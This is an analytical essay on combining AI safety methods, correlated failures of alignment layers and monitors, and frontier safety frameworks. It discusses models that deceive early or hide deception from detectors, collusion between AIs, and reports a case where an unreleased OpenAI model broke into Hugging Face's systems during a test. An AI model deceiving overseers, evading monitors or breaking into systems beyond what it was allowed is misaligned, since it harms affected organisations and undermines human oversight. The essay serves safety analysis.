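If training with a method raises a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, and a perfect score is 1, the method has closed half the gap and gets 0.5. A method that closes a quarter of the gap gets 0.25, but a table of ticks might give both methods the same mark.

Chen and colleagues also combined the results using the geometric mean, so that strengths couldn't hide a serious weakness. It multiplies the shares of the gap closed on each test and takes a root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60%, but a geometric mean of zero. If any one failure could cause a catastrophe, the geometric mean is closer to what a developer should want than a count of yeses. But it needs benchmarks, and nobody can yet run a benchmark on how a superhuman system will generalise,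 so a table of reasoned guesses may be the best available for conditions like that.

### A ladder of methods

An earlier attempt to match methods with failures used a single scale. Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) expanded on a thread by Chris Olah of Anthropic, who described a range of scenarios from "alignment is very easy" to "alignment is impossible". Each level except the last names what would be enough to make a transformative AI safe:

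1. Nothing special, because models behave sensibly by default
2. RLHF
3. Constitutional AI, a form of RLAIF
4. Scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise tasks they couldn't check alone
5. Scalable oversight improved by AI research assistants, including debate and iterated amplification
6. Oversight that uses advanced interpretability tools
7. Experiments on potentially catastrophic systems
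8. Theory that predicts how models will generalise before anyone builds them
9. A new kind of AI to replace deep learning
10. Nothing, because alignment is impossible

Martin calls the scale ordinal and guesses that difficulty jumps sharply between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8, so averaging the levels makes no sense. Someone who thinks levels 2 and 8 are equally likely would get an average of 5, but a plan for level 5 would suit neither case. RLHF is enough at level 2, so more of the money should go to problems such as misuse, whereas oversight fails at level 8.

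The probabilities of the levels can be added together if later methods solve everything that earlier ones solve. Suppose a funder gives levels 1 to 5 a combined probability of 70% and level 6 a probability of 10%. Methods up to level 5 then have a 70% chance of being enough, and getting level 6 to work would raise this to 80%. The calculation depends on the order of the levels, not the size of the jumps between them. One reader of Martin's post recommended assigning a probability to each level, because this makes people think about several scenarios instead of giving a single number for the chance of doom.

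Dung and Mai's table suggests that the ladder's main assumption is too simple. They give RLAIF every failure mode of RLHF plus collusion, which arises only because a second AI does the rating. Interpretability is higher on the ladder than debate, but in their table representation engineering fails under early deception and debate does not. The ladder and the table don't directly contradict each other, because Martin's later levels build on the earlier methods while Dung and Mai rate each method alone, and representation engineering is only one kind of interpretability. But if a new method can introduce a new way to fail, some people who add up the ladder's probabilities will be too optimistic.

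Martin was open to correction on the order and noted little agreement about which methods address which failures. A table suits that uncertainty better than a ladder because it doesn't require putting the methods in a single order.

### Reading down the columns

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, proposed judging a line of research differently, by whether it helps to cover the range of reasonable assumptions about advanced AI. Krakovna argued that because nobody knows what advanced AI will look like, teams should work from different assumptions, which makes it more likely that at least some of them will be right. Krakovna's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work was controversial but rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

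Some researchers assumed future systems would resemble current ones, and so favoured experiments on current models, while others preferred theory. They also disagreed about whether to define safe behaviour explicitly or have models learn it from people. Krakovna also listed gaps, such as the safety of systems built from many separate modules.

Applied to Dung and Mai's table, this argument suggests reading down the columns to find conditions that few methods survive. Only Scientist AI has a "no" for generalisation, which makes it valuable to a portfolio even if its total number of failure modes is uncertain. Three methods have a "no" for deception in the printed table, but according to the text, iterated amplification should not be one of them, which leaves only debate and Scientist AI. Neither is part of the standard training that Dung and Mai describe. The printed table therefore makes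 the gap in protection against deception look smaller than it is, and correcting it strengthens the case for research on early deception.

This is a better use of the table than adding up rows, because it doesn't treat a "yes" for cost and a "yes" for collusion as interchangeable. It still can't show how much each gap matters. If the assumptions are mutually exclusive, a portfolio that covers ten of them, each with a 1% chance of being true, has a 10% chance of covering one that is true, while a single project that covers an assumption with a 50% chance of being true does five times better. By "reasonable", Krakovna presumably means to exclude the least likely assumptions, but a funder has to decide how likely an assumption must be to count.

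A failure mode that is missing from a table is harder to notice than one marked "yes" for every method. Arb Research's review covers about 70 research agendas and tags many of them with the problems they would help to solve if they succeeded. Two of these problems, an AI escaping from containment and somebody else deploying an unsafe superintelligence first, have no column in Dung and Mai's table. Dung and Mai also deliberately left out rows for monitoring, safety testing and governance, although they consider these promising parts of a defence, so someone who used the table as a complete list of options would never fund them.

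Comparing two such classifications also shows where people disagree. Arb Research tags work on finding concepts inside models as something that may help against dangerous generalisation, and describes it as a way to detect deceptive models whose behaviour looks perfectly safe. Dung and Mai give representation engineering, which relies on the same kind of work, a "yes" for both generalisation and deception. The conflict could be a mistake, because Arb Research's tags are best guesses and its team spent only about two hours on each entry.

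Another explanation is that Arb Research has in mind researchers who read a model's internal activity to monitor it. Dung and Mai worry most about developers who use that activity in training, because a model might learn to hide its deception instead of giving it up. Both could be right if monitoring the activity is safer than training on it. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model against a deception detector, using the detector only to monitor another copy, and comparing how often the detector misses deception in each.

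## Can such a table show which combination of methods to choose?

Developers rarely rely on a single safety method, so the probability that all their methods fail together (the joint failure probability) usually matters most. A method-versus-scenario table rates each method separately. Adding up those ratings doesn't give the value of a combination, because two good methods that fail in the same situations may protect little better than one.

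### Ten layers

Dung and Mai give the example of ten safety methods that each fail with probability 0.1, where a catastrophe happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, meaning that one method's failure doesn't change the chance that the others fail, the probability that all ten fail is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If the methods always fail together, it is 0.1, which is a billion times higher. A single method that failed with probability 0.01 would then be safer than all ten combined.

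Knowing only the individual probabilities, p₁ to pₙ, one can place the joint failure probability between two limits:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ joint failure probability ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

The upper limit holds because the methods can't all fail at once more often than the most reliable one fails. The lower limit rises above zero only when the methods are poor. For example, two methods that each fail 90% of the time must fail together at least 80% of the time. For the ten layers, the limits are 0 and 0.1. Zero is possible because the methods might all fail in different situations, so independence isn't the best case.

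Nobody could confirm the figure of one in ten billion by testing, since it would take about ten billion tests to expect a single joint failure. Butler and Finelli made this point about software at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

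### One bad scenario

Methods that each usually work can still fail together, as a simple example shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a bad scenario, such as models that learn to deceive their developers early in training. Methods A and B each fail with probability 0.9 in the bad scenario and 0.01 otherwise. Within each scenario, their failures are independent.

- Each method fails with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099, or 9.9%.
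- Both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.0811, or 8.1%.
- If their failures were independent overall, both would fail with probability 0.099² = 0.0098, or 0.98%.

The true figure is about eight times what it would be if the methods failed independently. Adding more methods of the same kind barely helps. Ten of them would still all fail together 3.5% of the time, compared with less than one time in ten billion if their failures were independent.

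A less reliable method can be the better one to add. Method C fails if, and only if, a second condition arises, which has a 20% chance of happening and is unrelated to the bad scenario. On its own, C fails twice as often as B. But A and C fail together only 0.099 × 0.2 = 2.0% of the time, a quarter as often as A and B, so a developer who already has A is safer adding C than B. Dung and Mai similarly say that research funding should often favour methods whose failures are less correlated with those of other methods, even over more reliable ones.

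Testing may not reveal the problem. If researchers test A and B only outside the bad scenario, they will see each method fail in 1% of cases and both fail in 1 case in 10,000, the rate they would expect if the failures were independent. If the bad scenario involves abilities that no model has yet, results from current models can look reassuring no matter how many tests researchers run.

### What ticks and crosses leave out

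A developer can't calculate a joint failure probability this way from ticks and crosses alone. The calculation requires knowing how likely each condition is, how often each method fails with and without it, whether the conditions tend to arise together, and whether the methods' failures are linked even within one condition.

In a table like Dung and Mai's, A and B would get a "yes" for the bad scenario and a "no" for the second condition, and C would get the opposite marks. The next table has the same marks, and only their meanings differ.

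| Assumption | A and B both fail | A and C both fail | Safer pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B fail 90% of the time in the bad scenario | 8.1% | 2.0% | A and C |
| A and B fail 20% of the time in the bad scenario | 0.4% | 0.6% | A and B |
| As in the first row, but the bad scenario arises only when the second condition does | 8.1% | 9.1% | A and B |

The better pair changes twice, even though every mark stays the same. In the last row, C adds almost nothing because it always fails in the scenario where A most needs support. Two columns of an alignment table could be linked in this way if, for example, deceptive models were also the most likely to collude.

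Even the first two rows assume that A and B fail independently once the bad scenario has arisen. This assumption matters little if each fails 90% of the time in that scenario, because both must then fail together between 80% and 90% of the time. It matters a lot if each fails 20% of the time, because both could then fail together anywhere from 0% to 20% of the time. Fault trees and Bayesian networks can represent dependence between failures, but somebody still has to estimate the numbers.

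### Debate with representation engineering

Dung and Mai recommend one combination, debate with representation engineering. They write that the two together prevent almost all the failure modes, and that this is a large opportunity if the methods are compatible. If we count a column as covered when at least one of the two methods has a "no" there, the pair covers six of the seven columns, all except dangerous generalisation.

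Representation engineering alone covers five of those columns. Debate adds only protection against early deception, so the case for using both methods rather than just representation engineering depends entirely on one mark that is still largely theoretical.

The rule also gives the wrong answer for cost. A method that survives collusion between AIs may protect a system when the other method fails, but a developer who uses both has to pay for both, so the pair is affordable only if the combined cost is. Dung and Mai mark representation engineering as affordable and debate as unclear, so the affordability of the pair is unclear at best. The next table pairs representation engineering with each of the other methods, using the marks as printed.

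| Partner for representation engineering | Columns covered by either method | Columns covered if the developer pays for both |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | 7 | 6 |
| Debate | 6 | 5, plus cost unclear |
| Iterated amplification | 6 | 5 |
| RLHF, RLAIF or weak-to-strong | 5 | 5 |

Under the simple rule, Scientist AI is the best partner for representation engineering because the pair covers all seven columns. The pair also counts as having no cost problem, because representation engineering is cheap, although Scientist AI is not. But a developer who combines two methods has to pay for both, and debate is then a better partner than RLHF only if debate turns out to be affordable.

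Covering a column also provides less protection than it seems to. For each of the five failure modes between cost and generalisation, exactly one of debate and representation engineering has a "no", so the pair has only one working layer if that failure mode arises. Defence-in-depth is supposed to provide several. Early deception undermines representation engineering, while extreme capability, collusion, emergent misalignment or difficulty in judging undermines debate. If deception arises together with any of the other four, both methods can fail. Suppose there is a 30% chance of early deception and an independent 50% chance that people can't judge AI work reliably. Both would arise 15% of the time, leaving the pair exposed even though the table shows both columns as covered.

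The methods may also be hard to combine. Representation engineering fits easily into the usual way of building models, in which developers align a model after it has acquired most of its abilities. For debate, Dung and Mai assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process. They don't know whether adding a small amount of debate training to the usual process would prevent deception from emerging early. If the debate training came too late, a model might already be deceptive when developers applied representation engineering, which is weak in that situation.

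The simple rule makes more sense for a funder who wants several options but doesn't intend to use them all at once. Dung and Mai point out that methods kept in reserve can be useful if conditions change. If Scientist AI proves too expensive, a developer could use representation engineering instead, so covering the cost column with either method is reasonable. But switching works only if somebody notices in time that a method has failed. It is plausible that developers would notice excessive costs, which will appear in their accounts, but much less plausible that they would notice deception.

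### Programs that fail together

Engineers have tested the assumption of independence directly. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students agreed not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests.

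When Knight and Leveson ran each of the programs on the same million inputs, six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, more than one program failed. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, there would have been about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Many of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not always on a computer with limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Different backgrounds didn't prevent shared faults, since programs from the two universities failed on the same inputs, and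 the programmer with the most experience of such systems made several of the same mistakes as others.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. Hard inputs would then correspond to the bad scenario for A and B. Alignment methods may fail together for a similar reason, since two research teams that share no code or staff can still both depend on people being able to recognise a good answer.

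Some researchers, led by Algirdas Avizienis, objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that nobody had shown this with data, and that a NASA study of 20 other programs had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

Their reply also shows that redundancy worked quite well. Single programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while systems of three programs failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the three-program systems would have failed on roughly 0.0001% of inputs, judging by the individual programs' failure rates. The actual rate was more than thirty times higher.

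In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the same kind of entry test. In a million new tests, more than one program failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

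Voting reduced failures here too, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed, while the others failed about 416 times on average, slightly more than the average single program. The choice of programs therefore matters a great deal. Ron and colleagues could tell the good groups from the bad ones because they had a record of which inputs each program got wrong. Alignment researchers have no such record for most of their methods.

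### AI models that make the same mistakes

Correlated errors between AI models matter for safety because many methods use one model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, so the problem may grow as models improve.

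When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistakes. A developer who adds an AI judge as an extra layer of protection therefore gets less protection than they would expect from the judge's accuracy alone.

They also simulated a job market, which shows joint failure directly. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor matches for the job, so shared error doesn't explain the whole 20%. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects can't count on another model to correct the mistake.

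Later results are similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from earlier work on different questions. Forecasting also exaggerates the correlation somewhat, since an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

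How a developer combines methods can matter as much as which ones it combines. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 were rarely wrong together. But a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, because the correct models were often outvoted. The same choice arises with safety methods. If several monitors vote on whether to stop a dangerous action, a good monitor can be outvoted. If any one of them can stop the action, a single good monitor is enough, but every extra monitor brings more false alarms.

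These experiments tested programs, exam answers and forecasts, and most involved ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate deception, so they can't show how strongly the failures of debate and representation engineering are correlated. But they show that independent failure is a poor default assumption, even when the components come from different people or companies.

### Dividing a budget

Funders have to decide what to pay for as well as what works together. Cox warned against using the categories of a risk matrix to allocate resources. The categories describe the size of a risk, but a funder needs to know how much a given project would reduce it. A huge risk that nobody knows how to reduce might deserve less money than a moderate one with a cheap fix. According to Wall, a manager with a fixed budget needs to know the risk reduction and cost of every option, and a matrix contains neither.

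Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, extended the argument to any method that scores projects one at a time. Funders commonly rank projects and fund them from the top until the money runs out. This doesn't reduce risk as much as possible when the projects' benefits are uncertain and correlated, as they often are in practice. Cox recommended choosing the whole set of projects together, as an investor chooses a portfolio.

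Suppose a company expects 100 deaths from misuse of its model and has $10 million to spend on safeguards. The numbers are invented.

| Project | Cost | Deaths prevented alone | Extra deaths prevented if the company already has the question filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks dangerous questions | $6 million | 40 | – |
| Filter that blocks dangerous answers | $4 million | 36 | 6 |
| Identity checks on users | $4 million | 20 | 20 |

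A risk matrix might rate both filters high and the identity checks medium. A manager who funded the highest-rated projects first would buy the two filters, which together prevent only 46 deaths because they mostly stop the same attacks. Buying the question filter and the identity checks instead would cost the same $10 million and prevent 60 deaths.

Dividing each benefit by its cost doesn't fix the ranking. The answer filter comes first, at 9 deaths prevented per $1 million, followed by the question filter at 6.7 and the identity checks at 5, so the manager would still buy both filters. A more careful manager might recalculate the benefits after each purchase, and would then buy the answer filter followed by the identity checks. Together these prevent 56 deaths and leave $2 million, which is too little to buy anything else on the list. This is better but still not the best choice, which the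 manager can find only by comparing whole combinations.

Comparing combinations is easy with three projects but much harder with a real list. The 105 research areas in O'Brien and colleagues' survey form 5,460 pairs and 187,460 groups of three. No panel of experts will estimate the overlap in all of them. A funder could instead estimate how each project would perform in a few scenarios and calculate the overlap from that, as in the model of A and B. Dung and Mai's table already has a suitable layout, since replacing its 49 marks with probabilities would supply much of the input.

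Projects also vary in size. The first $1 million for a research area might pay for its most promising experiment, and the tenth million for something much less useful. A funder therefore needs to know what the next million would achieve given everything already funded, and a single rating for the area can't show that.

### Is a rough check good enough?

Defenders of such tables could reply that nobody has most of these numbers, and that a rough check for shared weaknesses is still better than ignoring dependence. The scenario model supports them when the shared weakness is severe. With the original numbers, A and C would fail together slightly less often than A and B even if C's condition had an 80% chance of arising. A developer who avoided combining methods that share a weakness would therefore choose correctly despite being badly wrong about how reliable C was. The check goes wrong more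 easily when the shared weakness is mild, as in the example where A and B fail only 20% of the time in the bad scenario.

It also depends on recognising which methods are really different. Kim and colleagues measured how much obvious labels help with this. On the test set that covered 349 models, having the same developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement between two models' errors, and having the same architecture with about 8. Checking labels is therefore somewhat useful, but these effects are small beside the average agreement of 42%. The conditions under which a method fails should be more informative than the name of its developer, and Dung and Mai's columns are meant to record those conditions.

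The table is most useful for rejecting claims of safety. Even without exact probabilities, it shows that a company shouldn't count RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation as three independent layers. Dung and Mai add that if methods do share their failures, developers should be more cautious about building and releasing potentially catastrophic systems. Choosing between the remaining combinations is harder, because several have similar numbers of marks and their ranking depends on figures that the table lacks.

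Some of those numbers are within reach. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures shared error by taking the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and finding the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Researchers could adapt this to safety methods by building a set of deliberately misaligned models, applying each method separately to copies of every one, and recording which models remain dangerous:

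overlap = models on which both methods fail / models on which at least one method fails

For A and B, the overlap would be about 69%, compared with 5% if their failures were independent. A hundred test models would probably be enough to distinguish the two cases, because both methods would fail on about eight models instead of one. This holds only if the bad scenario is as common among the test models as it is in reality, but researchers can't build examples of every condition they worry about. Where they can't, a cautious developer could assume the upper limit and treat a combination of methods as no safer than its most reliable member until there is evidence that the others fail at different times.

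## Do the risk levels in frontier safety frameworks share the faults of matrices?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use the capability thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need their strongest safety methods. Each company works out how a model could contribute to a disaster, describes the abilities the model would need, tests for those abilities and sets safeguards for models that have them. The thresholds could share some of the faults of risk matrices, although they are not matrices themselves because they have no likelihood axis.

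### Three sets of thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two levels for each. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it could open a kind of route with no precedent. OpenAI first runs automated tests with thresholds set in advance, and experts investigate further if necessary. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, then judges from all the evidence whether the model has reached either level. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

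Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 (April 2026) added lower Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches a critical level, the company generally has to write a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before releasing it. A model that reaches no level counts as acceptable without further argument.

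Anthropic used to have numbered AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the levels with a table. For each threshold, one column gives the company's own plans and another gives stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

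The three companies define their thresholds for helping less skilled attackers build biological or chemical weapons as follows:

| Company | Who the model helps | What it helps them do | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
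| Anthropic | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Filters, access controls, attack testing and security controls |
| Google DeepMind (Critical Capability Level) | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at a severe scale | Security against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, safeguards and a safety case |

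The companies measure a model's help against different baselines, even though these definitions sound similar. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. A model that adds a lot to the tools of 2021 might add much less to the models of 2023, so passing the threshold means different things at different companies.

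### From four levels to two

Under its first Preparedness Framework, introduced in December 2023, OpenAI used a scorecard to rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy (OpenAI, 2023). It rated each model before and after adding safeguards. After safeguards, every score had to be medium or lower for OpenAI to release the model, and high or lower for OpenAI to develop it further.

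The 2025 edition dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because, OpenAI explained, they had no operational role in the work. It also removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of areas for further research.

OpenAI also changed the risk level to describe only what a model can do. Under the 2023 rules, a good filter could lower a model's score from high to medium. The model stays High under the 2025 rules, and OpenAI judges separately whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is an improvement because a single label no longer mixes the strength of the model with that of the filter.

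On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety framework. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than its current framework. Most of the framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traced the decision to two events. During a test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An upcoming model, Astra, also seemed to be reaching the Critical level for cybersecurity.

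Some of the new approach has since appeared. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. However, OpenAI still uses the two levels. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, dated 17 November 2026, lists separate evaluations for High and Critical biological abilities.

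### How Astra became Critical

Astra shows how a rating moves in practice. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

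On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of test results and expert assessments. It had rated all its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High or lower.

The designation came on 1 September, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this test, Astra gained control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less text. It also found and used two unreported flaws.

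Experts then tried Astra on well-defended real software. Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it doesn't show that every part of the definition is met. The published examples cover a browser, an operating system and V8, while the first condition requires "many" critical systems and flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI had to judge that a model that could do this much could probably do the rest. That judgement seems sensible, but another assessor could have made it earlier or later. In late July, experts were already arguing that OpenAI's models might have crossed the company's red lines, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's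 rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

Most of the changes came before the designation:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
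| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |

The rating explains only part of this. The extra monitoring of Astra resulted from the judgement of 7 August, but the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra played no part. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. The main effect on users was that OpenAI at first limited access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

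OpenAI's rule for a Critical model was to halt further development until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. By the time it designated Astra as Critical, OpenAI had restarted the large run and declared the safeguards good enough, so the designation does not seem to have halted any further work. The rule requires OpenAI only to specify the safeguards, and the company decides what the Critical standard is. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework in August 2026.

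### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) brings these thresholds closer to a risk matrix. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, they define risk tiers for each systemic risk, or use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and must include at least one that the model has not reached.

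Signatories also estimate the probability and severity of each harm. The estimates can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and the Code lists risk matrices, risk scores and probability distributions as acceptable formats. One of its examples pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and another gives a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. A company could therefore comply using only the kind of words that Budescu and colleagues' readers interpreted so differently. If a competitor submitted numbers for the same risk, a regulator would struggle to compare the two estimates.

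Finally, signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and have to justify it. This may be the most useful of the three requirements, because the forecasts can later be checked against what happened. A forecast also gives a company time to prepare. OpenAI announced its view that Astra might be Critical within a day of reaching it, and then spent weeks moving its research onto more secure systems.

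OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets the Code and California's law. It has three tiers each for cybersecurity, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of these risks, but the tier tables describe only abilities. The third cybersecurity tier has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold, so Astra has presumably reached it. If so, OpenAI would need to add a fourth tier to have one that Astra has not reached.

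The missing tier also shows that Critical has no upper limit, a fault it shares with the top class of a matrix. A later model that could break into ten times as many systems as Astra would get the same rating, and the rating alone would not show that it needed stronger safeguards.

### Why a trigger needs less than a ranking

Several criticisms of matrices don't apply to a capability threshold. Cox's complaint that a typical matrix can reliably order only a small share of random pairs of risks matters to someone ranking ten risks, but a company deciding whether Astra needs extra safeguards only has to compare it with one threshold. If two models are both past the threshold, it doesn't matter that they have the same rating, as long as the same safeguards are enough for both.

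Relabelling the levels on either side of a threshold, say from 1 and 2 to 1 and 100, also doesn't affect the result, because nobody multiplies or averages the labels. By contrast, rankings from NVIDIA's 1-to-64 hazard score depend on the labels. Disagreement between assessors matters only when it puts them on opposite sides of the threshold.

A rough calculation shows how little precision a trigger may need. Suppose extra safeguards would cost $100 million, mostly in delays. If the model really is past the line, releasing it without them would cause an expected $20 billion of damage, and the safeguards would prevent half of that. The company should add them if

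probability that the model is past the line × 0.5 × $20 billion > $100 million,

which means whenever the probability is above 1%. One expert might say 2% and another 60%, and both would give the same advice. With these invented numbers, the company doesn't need to settle their disagreement.

This also explains why acting on "cannot rule out" can be better than waiting for proof. But OpenAI presumably doesn't mean the phrase literally, since nobody can rule out a one-in-a-billion chance. Its threshold for acting is somewhere between one in a billion and 60%, and it would help outsiders to know roughly where.

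The defence works only if the threshold is in the right place and the response to crossing it is adequate. A threshold that is too high produces the equivalent of a false green. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates this. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses that it considered riskiest. The model that broke in was not monitored because, according to the chief scientist's account to reporters, relayed by Constantin, the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. That lowers the threshold, but a model just below Sol's level could still do more than OpenAI expects.

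### Severity words and missing probabilities

Some terms in these frameworks are clearly defined. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is much better than an undefined "catastrophic". But in its governance framework, OpenAI also includes harms above 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, to match the legal definitions. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore be severe under the governance framework but not under the Preparedness Framework.

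Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, giving existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples. Some of its thresholds are more specific. The one for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. One way to cross the threshold for automated research is for AI progress to double in speed, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. Assessors could still disagree about how much of the increase was due to automation, but they would be arguing about the same quantity.

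The larger gap is in how the companies decide that a model is safe enough. A company makes this second judgement after a model crosses a threshold, and none of the three frameworks sets a maximum probability of disaster for it. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google DeepMind requires an "acceptable level" of residual risk, and Anthropic recommends a "strong argument". The release decision therefore depends less on the carefully worded thresholds than on phrases that reasonable people could interpret very differently.

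The frameworks do use some probability words. For example, Anthropic recommends that companies with highly automated research make a strong argument that their models either have no dangerous goals from training or are "otherwise unlikely" to cause catastrophic harm by themselves. Anthropic surely means a much smaller probability than the 33% that Budescu and colleagues' median reader had in mind, but outsiders can't tell whether it is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

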